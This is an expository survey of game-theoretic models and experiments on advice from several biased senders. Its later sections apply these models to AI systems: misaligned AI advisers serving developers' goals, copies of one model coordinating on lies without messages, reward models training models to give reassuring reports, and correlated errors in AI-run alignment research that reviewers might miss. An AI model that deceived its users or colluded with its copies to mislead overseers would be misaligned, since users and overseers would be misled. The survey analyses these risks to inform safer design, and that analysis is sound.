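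Ambrus and Takahashi object that real budgets have limits. Suppose the best budget is 50% for education, 30% for the military and 20% for healthcare. If the right-wing analyst reports 80% for education and the other analyst truthfully reports 30% for the military, the two reports add up to 110%. The policymaker knows that someone has lied, but he doesn't know who, and he has to respond in a way that would have deterred either of them.

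In this example, the decision-maker can punish both analysts by responding to impossible reports with a budget that spends everything on healthcare. Education and the military then get nothing, which is the worst possible outcome for two strongly biased analysts. Ambrus and Takahashi show that when the possible states are bounded, full revelation remains possible under arbitrarily large biases only if some outcome punishes both senders in this way.

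With other biases, no such outcome exists. Suppose the left-wing analyst wants to move money from the military to education, while the right-wing analyst wants to move it from healthcare to the military. The left-wing analyst's worst budget is all military, and the right-wing analyst's is all healthcare. If the left-wing analyst reports that all the money should go to healthcare and the right-wing analyst reports that it should all go to the military, any response would benefit at least one of them if that analyst were the one lying. With large enough biases, the analysts can't reveal everything they know.

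Full revelation is always possible if the biases are small relative to the range of states, but the receiver may again have to respond drastically to tiny disagreements between the senders. Ambrus and Takahashi also consider equilibria in which a small discrepancy changes the action only slightly. If the states form a two-dimensional region with a smooth boundary and the biases point in different directions, no such equilibrium is fully revealing, however small the biases are. But unless the biases are directly opposed, some information usually gets through in such an equilibrium, even when the biases are very large.

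### When lies are costly

Cheap-talk models with two senders always have an equilibrium in which one babbles and the receiver listens only to the other. In *A Case for Competition in Information Provision*, Sanesi and Vaccari (2026) point out that this can't happen if lying itself lowers a sender's payoff. An ignored sender would tell the truth to avoid that loss, and the receiver would then want to listen to her.

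Suppose a drug's net benefit is equally likely to be anything from −1 to 1, and the receiver wants to prescribe it if the benefit is positive. A sender gains the benefit plus 0.6 from a prescription, and a lie of size x reduces her payoff by x². Sanesi and Vaccari's formulas imply that in her best equilibrium she claims a benefit of 0.28 for every drug whose true benefit is between −0.28 and 0.28. The receiver then prescribes the harmful drugs with benefits above −0.28. If lying carried no penalty, he would prescribe every drug with a benefit above −0.6.

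The receiver makes fewer mistakes when a second sender, with the opposite bias and the same lying cost, also reports. Both senders tell the truth about drugs outside that range. Inside it, each sometimes lies, and the receiver follows the more extreme report.

Whether a second sender helps the receiver depends on which equilibria one compares. A receiver who is sceptical enough can learn almost everything from a single sender, and would then do worse with two. Sanesi and Vaccari therefore apply the same restriction on beliefs to both cases. They find that an opposed second sender helps the receiver if the second sender's lying cost is high enough, because she then challenges the first sender while adding few lies of her own.

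Fully revealing equilibria also exist with two opposed senders, but *Competition in Signaling* (Vaccari, 2021) shows that they all depend on implausible jumps in the receiver's beliefs. In the equilibria that pass the paper's tests, the receiver learns almost every state with some probability and extreme states with certainty.

### Three or more senders

A disagreement between two senders doesn't reveal who lied, but a disagreement among three can. Suppose the receiver believes any report that all senders, or all but one, agree on. If the drug doesn't work and two senders say so, the third can't change his action by saying "favourable". Lying would only lower her payoff, so she tells the truth. Sanesi and Vaccari prove that this gives a fully revealing equilibrium with three or more senders, whatever the direction of their biases.

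The argument covers only one sender lying at a time. If two of the three senders say "favourable" about a bad drug, the receiver believes them, and each gains if the prescription adds more to her payoff than lying subtracts. They don't need an explicit agreement. Suppose a prescription adds 1 to each sender's payoff and lying subtracts 0.1. If a sender thinks each of the other two will lie independently with probability ε, her own lie decides the outcome when exactly one of the other two lies, which has probability 2ε(1 − ε). She will therefore lie if she puts ε at a little over 5%.

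Sanesi and Vaccari state that their result doesn't rule out coordinated lies or show that the truthful equilibrium is the only one. They also don't claim that their restriction on beliefs, which picked out an equilibrium for one or two senders, would select the truthful one. The receiver's trust in matching reports is an assumption, and it is hardest to justify when senders have the same bias or can coordinate.

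### Competition between senders who commit

Opposed senders reveal much more if they commit to reporting rules in advance. In the drug example, one sender always wants the prescription and the other never does. If the first were the only sender, she would use the persuasion rule that gets two thirds of all drugs prescribed.

Her opponent can now defeat this rule with a very weak test that passes 1% of good drugs and fails all others. If a drug with a favourable report fails this test, the receiver's belief that it is good falls from 75% to 74.8%, so he doesn't prescribe it. He prescribes only the drugs that pass, which are 0.5% of the total.

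If the first sender reveals everything, her opponent has nothing to add, and she is guaranteed prescriptions for the half of drugs that work. Her opponent can also reveal everything, so she can't get more than a half in equilibrium. Any rule that hides something lets her opponent push her below a half. The receiver therefore learns the truth, even though the same two senders could tell him nothing through cheap talk.

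Two senders who both want the prescription may not help the receiver at all. If one uses the best persuasion rule and the other stays silent, neither can gain by changing her rule. It is also an equilibrium for both to reveal everything, since neither can hide what the other reveals.

*Reaping the Informational Surplus in Bayesian Persuasion* (Gradwohl, Hahn and colleagues, 2020) describes a general result by Gentzkow and Kamenica that, under their assumptions, adding senders can't reduce the information revealed to a receiver who sees every sender's report. Li and Norman later showed that the result can fail if any of these assumptions doesn't hold.

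In a common variation, each sender knows only part of the state. Teja, Ghalme and Gujar (2026), in *Multi-Sender Bayesian Persuasion with Imperfect Information*, give the example of two sellers who each know the quality of their own product. A buyer wants at most one product and buys only if he is at least 50% sure it is good.

Suppose two sellers' products are each good 40% of the time, independently, and one seller always tells the truth. If the other does too, she makes a sale 32% of the time. If she instead calls two thirds of her bad products good as well, the buyer is 50% sure of any product she recommends, and he buys it whenever her rival's is bad. Her sales rise to 48%, so truth-telling by both isn't an equilibrium. In this example, truth-telling by both is an equilibrium only when at least two thirds of products are good. Her rival is then likely to have a product that the buyer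 knows is good, and she can compete with it only if he is just as sure of hers.

Teja and colleagues show that a buyer who commits in advance to a purchasing policy can always induce truthful reports and get his highest possible payoff. For instance, he could commit to buying only what he is certain is good. This benefit comes more from his commitment than from competition, since the same policy would force a single sender in the drug example to tell the truth.

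### Competing to be the only adviser

The receiver may learn more if he listens to only one sender. In an example by Gradwohl and colleagues, a policy is equally likely to be beneficial or harmful, and the policymaker gets 1 for the right decision and 0 for the wrong one. Each of two experts independently shares the policymaker's preferences with a small probability ε, and otherwise always wants the policy. The experts commit to reporting rules before they learn their own preferences.

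Suppose ε is 10% and each expert recommends whatever she wants. The policymaker gets 0.55 if he hears one expert and 0.595 if he hears both. These rules form an equilibrium when he hears both, so competition barely helps him. But if he first compares the experts' rules and then hears only the expert he chooses, he gets 1 in every equilibrium.

The experts' preferences differ often enough that each wants the decision maker to listen to her. An expert always gets the decision she wants if he picks her, but gets it 91% of the time if he picks her rival. She therefore gains by revealing slightly more than her rival so that he picks her. Her rival has the same incentive, and Gradwohl and colleagues prove that both end up revealing full information.

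This happens for any ε above zero. At zero, both experts always want the same thing and don't care which of them the receiver hears, so they can both tell him nothing useful. An independent chance of alignment matters even if it is far too small to make an expert's word credible by itself.

Competition for a job can also lead senders to reveal their biases. In *Communicating Bias* (Bhattacharjee, Ghosh and Shekhar, 2024), experts announce their biases before the receiver hires one of them. The hired expert then learns the state and advises the receiver as in Crawford and Sobel's model. The paper shows that when there is only one expert, she never reveals her bias truthfully in an informative equilibrium.

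An expert may reveal her bias truthfully when she has a rival. In one example, each expert's bias is either 1/6 or 1/5. If both experts announce the same bias, the receiver hires one at random and listens to her. If the announcements differ, he hires the one who announced the lower bias but ignores her advice. An expert with the higher bias who claims the lower one is therefore more likely to get the job but less likely to have influence. She tells the truth if she thinks her rival probably has the higher bias too. Both kinds of expert announce their biases truthfully when the chance that an expert has the higher bias is between 61% and 81%.

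The decision maker loses the information in the advice he ignores. When the chance of a high bias is 70%, his expected loss is 0.069, compared with 0.057 if he hires someone at random without asking about biases. Bhattacharjee and colleagues give another example in which they say announcements help him, but its numbers don't meet their condition for ruling out three-message equilibria without announcements. The case that he gains from learning the biases this way is therefore weak.

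### AI systems with different biases

*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) applies competition with commitment to a user who consults several misaligned AI systems. Each developer wants the user's decision to serve its own goals and commits to how its system will converse, for example by fixing the model's weights before release.

The main assumption is that the user's utility lies near the convex hull of the systems' utilities, meaning that some weighted average of their goals comes close to his. If system i's utility is Uᵢ and the user's is u, there must be non-negative weights wᵢ and a constant c such that, for every action and state,

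|w₁U₁ + … + wₖUₖ + c − u| ≤ ε

where k is the number of systems and ε is a small error. No single system has to be close to the user.

Suppose a doctor chooses between drugs A and B, which are equally likely to be the right one for a patient. His payoff is 1 for the right choice and 0 for the wrong one. The maker of each drug offers an AI system whose payoff is the same as the doctor's, plus 2 if he prescribes that maker's drug.

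| Right drug | Doctor's choice | System A | System B | Average | Doctor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| A | B | 0 | 3 − 1 = 2 | 1 | 0 |
| B | A | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B | B | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Each system always has higher utility when its own drug is prescribed. But the average of their utilities is always the doctor's plus 1, so the condition holds exactly. If the doctor learns which drug is right, each system's expected utility is 2. If he is right only 70% of the time, their expected utilities add up to 3.4, so at least one system gets 1.7 or less. That system would do better by revealing everything, and the other couldn't prevent it. The doctor therefore always chooses the right drug in equilibrium.

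Collina and colleagues prove this kind of guarantee for every equilibrium if a perfectly aligned system could have led the user to his best action. They also show that if the user reports his beliefs honestly during the conversation and chooses slightly at random, favouring better actions, he does nearly as well as with an aligned system under a weaker condition on what he could learn. If he instead tests all the systems and then uses only the best one, the guarantee holds without further assumptions about the information. Unlike Gradwohl and colleagues, they don't assume that any system has a chance of being aligned.

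The guarantee depends on the two systems committing to how they will report before they see the patient's data. If they could choose each message afterward, they would be like the opposed senders whose cheap talk had no influence.

It can also fail if the user's utility is outside the hull. Suppose both systems get the extra 2 when the doctor prescribes A, so every average of their goals also favours A. If both say nothing and he prescribes A when in doubt, he is right only half the time, but each system gets 2.5 instead of the 2 it would get by revealing the truth. There is another equilibrium in which both systems reveal everything, but nothing leads them to choose it.

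A market with opposed systems can have the same gap. If the manufacturers of drugs A and B have competing systems, but no system promotes a third drug that is a cheap generic, every average of the two systems' goals is biased against the generic.

To test whether the condition is realistic, Collina and colleagues used a language model's judgments of 1,000 ethical scenarios as a stand-in for a user's utility. They made 100 imperfect copies by rewording the model's prompt. A weighted average of the copies matched the original judgments much better than any one copy. They found similar results for film ratings, and for survey answers with real people in place of the user. These tests show that averaging can cancel different errors, but not that developers would compete by revealing information. In small simulations of the version where the user picks one system, the user did at least as well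 as the theory predicted.

Adding systems helps only if they have different biases from the existing ones. If a hundred systems all favour drug A, the doctor's utility is as far outside the hull as it was with two.

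## Correlated senders and shared training

Senders can share more than a bias. Ten analysts at one bank may all want to sell its shares, use the same flawed spreadsheet, rely on the same news source, or be able to agree on what to say. Each of these affects the receiver differently, and some can help him. Copies of one AI system may share all four.

### A shared bias

Return to the drug example with honest and upward-biased senders. Suppose that with probability ρ all n senders have the same type, so they are either all honest or all biased. Otherwise their types are independent. ρ is then also the correlation between any two senders' types. If the drug doesn't work, the chance that all n senders are biased, and so all call it favourable, is

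ρβ + (1 − ρ)βⁿ

and the receiver's belief after n favourable reports is 1 ÷ [1 + ρβ + (1 − ρ)βⁿ].

Suppose 60% of senders are biased and five of them all say "favourable". If their types are independent, the receiver is 93% sure that the drug works. If the correlation ρ between their types is 0.2, he is 85% sure. If ρ is 1, he is 63% sure, the same as after a single report, and he doesn't prescribe.

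Adding more senders can't make up for the lost independence, because the chance that all of them are biased never falls below ρβ. With ρ at 0.2, even an unlimited number of favourable reports leaves the receiver only 89% sure, about as sure as four independent senders would make him. The table shows the critical share when he needs to be 75% sure.

| Number of senders | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 1 |
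|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.67 | 0.33 |

As n grows, the critical share approaches 1/(3ρ), or 1 if ρ is below a third. A small chance of a shared type therefore does little harm at this threshold, but it matters a great deal to a receiver who has to be 99% sure, because the limit is then 1/(99ρ). With ten independent senders, he can tolerate a biased share of 63%, but a 5% chance that all ten have the same type lowers this to 20%.

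The senders' types can also be negatively correlated, which helps the receiver. If he knows that exactly one of two senders is biased, two favourable reports prove that the drug works, even though each sender alone has a 50% chance of being biased, because one of the reports must come from the unbiased sender.

### Shared errors

Honest senders can be wrong together, as when several doctors rely on the same faulty blood test. Statisticians often summarise this with an effective sample size. Suppose the receiver averages n reports whose errors all have variance σ², and any two errors have correlation ρ. The variance of the average is σ²[1 + (n − 1)ρ]/n, compared with σ²/n if the errors are independent. The n reports are therefore as precise as

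n ÷ [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.2, ten reports are worth 3.6 independent ones and a hundred are worth 4.8. No number of reports is worth more than five.

The formula uses only correlations between pairs, so it can miss a tendency for three or more reports to be wrong together. Suppose three reports are each wrong 20% of the time and no two of them are correlated. If all three are independent, they are all wrong 0.8% of the time. But if the third is wrong whenever the other two are, they are all wrong 4% of the time, and the formula still counts them as three independent reports.

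Majority votes raise a similar problem. Under Condorcet's jury theorem, the majority is almost certain to be right if there are enough jurors, they err independently, and each is right more than half the time. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, apply the theorem to people who put one question to several AI systems. They point out that a larger panel also makes disagreement more visible. If 20 independent advisers are each right 90% of the time, the majority is right in more than 99.999% of cases, but at least two advisers take each side in 61%.

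Sasahara and colleagues also simulate advisers with correlated errors. Each adviser has a hidden score, partly common to all advisers and partly her own, and answers correctly if the score is below a cutoff. The table covers 14 advisers who are each right 70% of the time. Its last three columns show how many independent advisers would match the panel on three measures. The first measure comes from the paper, and the other two are calculated from its set-up.

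| Correlation of hidden scores | At least two advisers on each side | All 14 wrong | Equivalent number, by splits | Equivalent number, by all-wrong rate | Equivalent number, by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 1 in 20 million | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| 0.2 | 83% | 1 in 2,000 | 9.4 | 6.3 | 5.5 |
| 0.5 | 63% | 1 in 66 | 6.6 | 3.5 | 2.7 |

The formula gives the lowest numbers even though it uses the correlation between the errors themselves, which is only about 0.12 and 0.32 in the last two rows. A correlated panel is therefore not equivalent to any single number of independent advisers. A user who judged this panel by how often its members disagree would underestimate how often they are all wrong.

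Correlation doesn't always make the majority less accurate. In one of the paper's examples, three advisers are all right 50% of the time, two are right 30% of the time, and none is right 20% of the time. Each adviser is right 70% of the time and their errors are strongly correlated, but the majority is right 80% of the time, compared with 78% if the errors were independent. However, when all three agree, they are right only 71% of the time, compared with 93% if the errors were independent.

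Unanimous agreement can become less convincing as the number of senders grows. Suppose all senders in the drug example are honest and right 80% of the time, and there is a 20% chance that they all rely on the same test and so are right or wrong together. One favourable report makes the receiver 80% sure that the drug works. Three make him 92% sure, but ten make him only 86% sure and 20 only 81%. Twenty independent senders would almost never all agree, so their agreement suggests that they relied on one test. If 16 of them said "favourable" and four said "unfavourable", he would know that they had not all relied on the same test, and he would be almost certain that the drug works.

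The receiver can check for this problem without knowing the right answers, by testing whether his advisers disagree less often than independent ones would. Sasahara and colleagues suggest such a test, but warn that easy questions also reduce disagreement and that differences in the advisers' accuracy can too. They also construct a correlated panel that disagrees more often than an independent one, so a normal amount of disagreement doesn't prove that the advisers are independent.

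### Shared information

If several senders report the same piece of evidence, the receiver should count it once. Having the same evidence also changes what biased senders choose to reveal. *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* studies this with senders who can hide but not forge evidence. Each sender may have no evidence, so the receiver can't be sure that a silent sender is hiding something.

Suppose the receiver's prior on state 1 is 1/2, and seeing the evidence would move his belief to a value drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. A sender has evidence half the time and wants his belief to be as high as possible. By the paper's equations, a lone sender discloses evidence that would leave him at least 41% sure of state 1 and hides anything worse. If she stays silent, he ends up 41% sure.

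The paper proves that a second sender doesn't change this cutoff if her evidence is independent and disclosure costs nothing. If both senders would see the same evidence, the effect depends on the direction of the second sender's bias.

| Second sender | First sender discloses evidence that supports a belief of at least |
|---|---|
| None | 41% |
| Independent evidence, either bias | 41% |
| Same evidence, also biased upward | 33% |
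| Same evidence, biased downward | 50% |

When both senders want the receiver to hold a high belief, silence from both is more suspicious than silence from one, because it is less likely that neither has seen the evidence. Each therefore has to disclose more. When the second sender wants a low belief, silence may mean that the second is hiding good news. Silence then does less harm to the first sender, who discloses less.

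The paper proves both effects for senders who get the evidence independently. It also concludes that some receivers would rather hear only one of two opposed senders, though no receiver in this example would prefer that. With both senders, any given piece of evidence comes out half the time, because each sender discloses what the other would hide. A single sender discloses evidence above the 41% cutoff half the time and never discloses evidence below it.

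The paper finds that when senders' evidence is independent, adding a sender makes the others disclose more if hiding evidence is costly, and less if disclosing it is costly. This holds whichever way the senders are biased.

### The ability to coordinate

In the drug example with a mix of honest and biased senders, coordination adds nothing to the effect of a shared bias, because biased senders already say "favourable" every time. Coordination matters when the receiver relies on biased senders to expose each other.

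The truthful equilibrium with two upward-biased senders worked because neither could get a bad drug prescribed if she lied on her own. If they can talk beforehand, they can agree that both will say "favourable". They need no contract or threat to enforce the agreement, because a sender who broke it by reporting honestly would lose the prescription.

The receiver can make such agreements harder by requiring more favourable reports, but this makes it easier to block good drugs. Suppose he has ten senders and prescribes only if at least k of them say "favourable". If everyone outside the agreement tells the truth, k senders can get a bad drug prescribed, and 11 − k can keep a good one off the market. If he requires all ten to agree, a single downward-biased sender can block every drug.

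Senders with opposed biases have less to agree on, because no lie about a single drug benefits both. They could still trade favours across several drugs or pay each other, so a receiver who relies on their opposed biases has to be confident that they have no other dealings.

### Receivers who ignore the correlation

The models so far assume that the receiver knows how his senders are related. A receiver with correlation neglect understands each report on its own but treats the reports as independent. *Persuasion with Correlation Neglect* (Levy, Moreno de Barreda and Razin, 2022) shows that one sender who controls enough reports can make such a receiver believe almost anything. An earlier working paper by Levy and colleagues applied the idea to a media owner with several news outlets.

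In the simplest method, the sender in the drug example commits to a reporting rule and sends the same report through m outlets. A receiver who thinks the outlets are independent updates his odds once for each outlet, so the sender can misreport a share (1/3)^(1/m) of the bad drugs and still leave him 75% sure that a drug works. The critical share is the same for m independent senders, because the receiver believes he is hearing from m of them.

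| Number of outlets | Share of bad drugs misreported | Receiver's average gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 0 |
| 2 | 58% | −0.37 |
| 5 | 80% | −0.70 |
| 10 | 90% | −0.84 |

The receiver knows that when there are ten outlets, each calls 90% of bad drugs "favourable". His only mistake is thinking that they do so independently.

Repetition is enough for a sender who wants the receiver to hold the same belief in every state, but not for one who wants him to be wrong in every state. In an example by Levy and colleagues, the prior is 1/2 and the sender succeeds if the receiver is at least two-thirds sure of the wrong state. She can succeed a third of the time with one signal, but no more than half the time however often she repeats it, because a signal that points towards a state has to be more common when that state is true.

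The sender can do better by making the signals disagree. She can keep each of ten signals right 60% of the time on average while arranging for all ten to be right in a third of cases and only four in the rest. When only four are right, the receiver cancels them against four of the wrong ones and follows the remaining two, which leave him about two-thirds sure of the wrong state. She therefore fools him two-thirds of the time, and with enough signals she can fool him almost every time. A receiver who understood the pattern would learn the state exactly.

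Levy and colleagues describe their analysis as a worst case. Their sender can use any number of signals and commits to the whole pattern in advance, and the receiver doesn't suspect that the signals are correlated.

### Receivers who don't know the correlation

A receiver may know how reliable each sender is but not how their reports are correlated. In *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information*, de Oliveira, Ishii and Lin (2021) study which strategy guarantees him the highest payoff whatever the correlation. They prove that, with two states and two actions, he can get the best guarantee by using the single best source and ignoring the rest.

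In one example, patients are equally likely to have Covid or flu, and a treatment gains 30 for a Covid patient and loses 20 for a flu patient. A cough occurs in 90% of Covid cases and 50% of flu cases, and a fever in 50% of Covid cases and 90% of flu cases. Nobody has studied how often the two symptoms occur together. Treating everyone with a cough gains 8.5 per patient on average, and no rule that also uses fever can guarantee a higher average.

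If the symptoms were independent given the disease, the best rule would be to treat everyone except patients with a fever and no cough, for an average gain of 8.75. But the true gain from that rule could be as low as 7.5, so assuming independence risks losing 1.0 to gain 0.25.

In the drug example, suppose the receiver has five senders and a fifth of all senders are biased. Following any one of them guarantees him an average gain of 0.2. Because the senders are equally good, acting only when all five say "favourable" guarantees the same gain, and it does better unless they always share a type. If 60% are biased, even the best single sender is worthless to him, so the cautious strategy is to ignore all five. But if ρ is 0.2, he then misses the gain of 0.23 per drug that he would have made by acting on five favourable reports.

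A decision maker with more actions to choose from may want several sources, using each for the choice it informs best. De Oliveira and colleagues show that if there is also a flu treatment with the same gains and losses as the Covid treatment, he should use the cough to decide on the Covid treatment and the fever to decide on the flu treatment.

### Learning about all senders from one

A shared type also has an advantage for the receiver, who can learn something about all the senders by checking one. Suppose he secretly tests one sender with a drug he already knows is useless. If she says "unfavourable", she is honest. By Bayes' rule, the chance that any other sender is biased then falls from β to (1 − ρ)β. If 60% of senders are biased and ρ is 0.5, it falls to 30%, which is below the critical share, so he can act on a favourable report from a sender he has never tested. If types were independent,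 he would learn nothing from the test about the other senders.

How much a shared type helps the receiver depends on how he uses the senders. If 100 senders each report on a different drug, and each has a 60% chance of being biased, testing one sender gives him an average total gain of 20 when they all share a type. With independent types, he would need to test all 100 to gain as much. But if five senders all report on the same drug, independent types are better for him. Five independent senders are worth 0.38 to him without any test, while five who share a type are worth only 0.20 even after a perfect test.

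Suppose unbiased senders always pass a test and biased senders pass half the time. If senders share a type but biased senders pass or fail independently, the receiver can learn about that type by testing several of them. The chance that they are all biased falls from 60% to 43% after one pass, 27% after two and 16% after three. But if biased senders all pass or all fail for the same reason, such as whether they recognise the test, further passes add no information and the chance stays at 43%.

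### Shared weights, data and reward models

AI systems can be alike in more ways than human advisers can. Two copies of a model have the same weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. Different models may have learned from much of the same text. Developers may also train them with the same reward model, a program that scores their answers.

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute discuss what this means for a plan to have AI systems research whether the next generation of AI is safe. They assume that the systems aren't deliberately sabotaging the research, and worry about errors that many papers share and reviewers miss. In their example, an AI system writes ten papers, each with evidence that its successor is safe, but all ten depend on the same theory of how AI systems behave.

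They don't put numbers on this example, but the effect could be large. Suppose the prior probability that the successor is safe is 1/2, and each paper independently reaches the right conclusion 80% of the time if the theory is correct. If the theory is wrong, all ten papers conclude that the successor is safe whether it is or not. A reader who treats ten favourable papers as independent will be more than 99.999% sure that it is safe. If there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong, the reader should be only 66% sure.

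Bowkis and colleagues expect AI-written research to have more correlated errors than human research, because AI systems share weights, data and training. They also expect training on human approval to leave the mistakes that reviewers are least likely to catch. Adding reviewers may not help much, since people share biases too. Relying on a few key papers would make the correlations simpler, but if an AI system picks the papers, someone has to trust its choice.

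These are arguments, not theorems, and the paper doesn't measure the correlations. Bayes' rule determines how much a given correlation weakens the evidence, but not how large the correlation is between two copies of a model or between models from different developers.

The biases of copies of one model probably have a ρ close to 1, although different instructions could give the copies different aims. For models that share only a reward model, ρ is harder to guess. Bowkis and colleagues argue that such models inherit the reward model's systematic biases. For example, if the reward model gives reassuring reports higher scores, the models may all learn to reassure.

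One common way to reduce errors is to ask the same model a question many times and take the majority answer. Sasahara and colleagues note that if the prompt and settings stay the same, the answers to a given question are independent draws. But the model's chance of being right varies between questions, and repetition doesn't change that. Suppose the model is right 95% of the time on half of all questions and 45% of the time on the rest, so its average accuracy is 70%. With enough repetitions, the majority is almost always right on the first half and almost always wrong on the second. The majority's overall accuracy therefore falls to about 50%, whereas 14 independent advisers with 70% accuracy on every question would reach 94% by majority vote.

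Models that learned from the same studies provide the evidence in those studies only once, however many of them repeat it. Under the disclosure result, two models with the same bias reveal more of the evidence than one only if each has its own chance of receiving it. If two copies always receive it together, silence from both is no more suspicious than silence from one, and the cutoff stays at 41%.

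Copies may be able to coordinate without exchanging messages, since they tend to respond to the same situation in the same way. In the earlier example with three biased senders, a prescription was worth 1 to each, and lying reduced a sender's payoff by 0.1. Suppose a sender thinks there is more than a 10% chance that the other two will do whatever she does, and that otherwise they will tell the truth. She then expects to gain by lying. She is treating her choice as evidence about theirs, and a sender who took their choices as fixed would not reason this way.

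Training could lead to the same result without such reasoning. The truthful equilibrium holds because a sender who lies alone gains nothing. But when the senders are copies that share weights, a training step that makes one more likely to lie makes them all more likely to lie, so training would rarely test what happens when only one lies.

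## Laboratory experiments with human senders and receivers

In the models, biased senders lie whenever lying benefits them, and receivers apply Bayes' rule. Laboratory experiments can test both assumptions, because the experimenter knows the state, sets the payoffs and sees every report. In most experiments, senders lie less than predicted, and receivers adjust for bias in the right direction but by the wrong amount.

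### Senders who tell more truth than the models predict

In *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games*, Cai and Wang (2006) tested Crawford and Sobel's model. The state was 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9. The receiver earned more the closer his action was to the state, while the sender wanted an action higher than the state by a fixed amount. Both players knew this bias, which ranged from 0.5 to 4. With a bias of 0.5, the sender can report the state truthfully in equilibrium, and with a bias of 4, babbling is the only equilibrium.

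Reports carried less information when the bias was larger, as the model predicts. But senders consistently revealed more, and receivers relied on the reports more, than in the most informative equilibrium. Average payoffs were still close to the predictions.

Hsieh and Wang (2016), in *Cheap Talk Games*, found similar behaviour among Taiwanese participants. According to *Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games* (2025), the same two results recur across 25 years of experiments. Less information gets through as interests diverge, but senders add something to the true number instead of reporting the intervals the theory predicts. This lets receivers infer more than they could in equilibrium.

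One common explanation is that people dislike lying, so they exaggerate less than they could. The other is that they reason only a few steps ahead. Suppose the state is 3 and the bias is 2. A sender who expects the receiver to believe her says 5. If she expects him to subtract 2, she says 7, and if she expects him to subtract 4, she says 9. Few people follow this reasoning all the way, so their reports still depend on the state even if they have no objection to lying. Hsieh and Wang sort their participants by how many of these steps they seem to take.

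Gneezy (2005), in *Deception*, gave senders a simpler choice. Only the sender knew how much two options, A and B, would pay each player. Option B always paid her more and the receiver less. She told the receiver which option would earn him more, and he then chose one. He never learned the payoffs, so he had little information besides her message, and 78% of receivers followed it. In a separate control, people chose between the same payoffs directly, without having to lie.

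| Sender's gain from B | Receiver's loss from B | Senders who lied | People who chose B when no lie was needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $1 | 36% | 66% |
| $1 | $10 | 17% | 42% |
| $10 | $10 | 52% | 90% |

People lied more when they gained more from it and less when the lie did more harm to the receiver. They were also much less willing to take money at the receiver's expense if they had to lie to get it, so concern for the receiver can't fully explain their honesty.

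Sutter (2009) found that some senders in a similar game told the truth to deceive the receiver, whom they expected to do the opposite of what the message suggested. An experimenter who counts only false statements as deception will therefore overestimate how many senders want the receiver to know the truth.

*Preferences for Truth-Telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2019) combines data from 90 studies with more than 44,000 participants in 47 countries. In a typical study, a person rolls a die in private and reports the result, and higher numbers pay more. On average, participants gave up about three quarters of what they could have gained by lying. Abeler and colleagues tested many possible explanations and concluded that people want both to be honest and to look honest.

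The size of the reward had little effect in those studies, but it matters in deception games like Gneezy's. *Incentives and cheating* points to the same difference. One reason may be that a sender in a deception game has to weigh her gain against someone else's loss. The game is also strategic, since she has to guess whether the receiver will believe her.

These results affect how to interpret the biased share, β. The models count a sender as biased if she would gain from misleading the receiver. In Gneezy's game every sender would gain, but between half and five sixths of them told the truth. If senders in the drug example lied at the same rates, the receiver could rely on favourable reports at the 17% rate in the second row of the table, which is well below the critical share of a third, but not at 36% or 52%. Someone who knows only how many advisers have a conflict of interest can therefore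 underestimate how far to trust them, by an amount that depends on what the advisers stand to gain.

### Does trust fall suddenly or gradually?

To find a critical share in the laboratory, an experimenter would have to vary the share of biased senders and see when receivers stop following their advice. *Damned if You Do, Damned if You Don't* (Kamijo, Kishishita and Shimokawa, 2026) comes closest to this design. In the experiment, 262 students at Waseda University in Japan served as advisers or guessers. Each guesser had to say whether a hidden pot was red or blue. Three fifths of the balls in the pot matched its colour. In each round the adviser drew three balls with replacement and recommended a colour. The pot stayed the same for ten or twenty rounds, and nobody learned its colour until the end.

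Unbiased advisers earned points when the guesser chose the right colour. Biased advisers earned points whenever the guesser chose the colour they favoured, which was equally likely to be red or blue. Guessers knew whether 50%, 20% or none of the advisers were biased.

When advisers might be biased, guessers followed their advice about 75% of the time, with no meaningful difference between the conditions in which 50% and 20% of advisers were biased. The rate was about 8 percentage points higher when advisers were known to be unbiased. That difference may not be due to bias alone, because pairs with advisers known to be unbiased played twenty rounds, while pairs with human advisers who might be biased played ten. With only about 20 guessers in each condition, the experiment could also have missed a modest difference between the 50% and 20% conditions.

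The theory predicts no threshold here. Both colours are equally likely, so the guesser needs to be only 50% sure to choose one. Biased advisers favour each colour equally often, so their recommendations are right half the time. Advice is therefore better than a guess if there is any chance that the adviser is unbiased. In the first round, an unbiased adviser who has seen three balls is right 65% of the time. Advice is right 62% of the time if a fifth of advisers are biased, and 57% of the time if half are. A guesser without information of his own should therefore follow the advice in every condition.

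The students didn't always follow the advice, and the pattern of their refusals suggests that they were trying to detect bias. When human advisers might be biased, a change of recommendation more than halved the odds that the guesser would follow it, and each further repetition of the same recommendation cut the odds by about a fifth. When guessers knew that the adviser was unbiased, they still resisted changes but no longer resisted repetition. Repetition is a sign of bias, since a biased adviser has no reason to change her recommendation, but a guesser with no other information gains nothing by acting on that suspicion.

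In other conditions, each guesser also drew one ball per round. Kamijo and colleagues found that these guessers followed wrong recommendations less often, and found no sign that they guessed correctly less often overall. In theory, the draw could have made the advice less useful, because guessers with their own information can have good reason to reject advice, and advisers who expect that may change what they say.

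Guessers were also more willing to follow a computer than a person. The computer was programmed with the same kinds of goals as the human advisers and to make errors 10% of the time, and guessers knew its rules. The gap was largest, at 15 percentage points, when the adviser was in fact biased and so least deserved trust. However, these computers followed simple published rules, and guessers may respond differently to an AI system whose aims they can't inspect.

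### Credibility chosen by the experimenter

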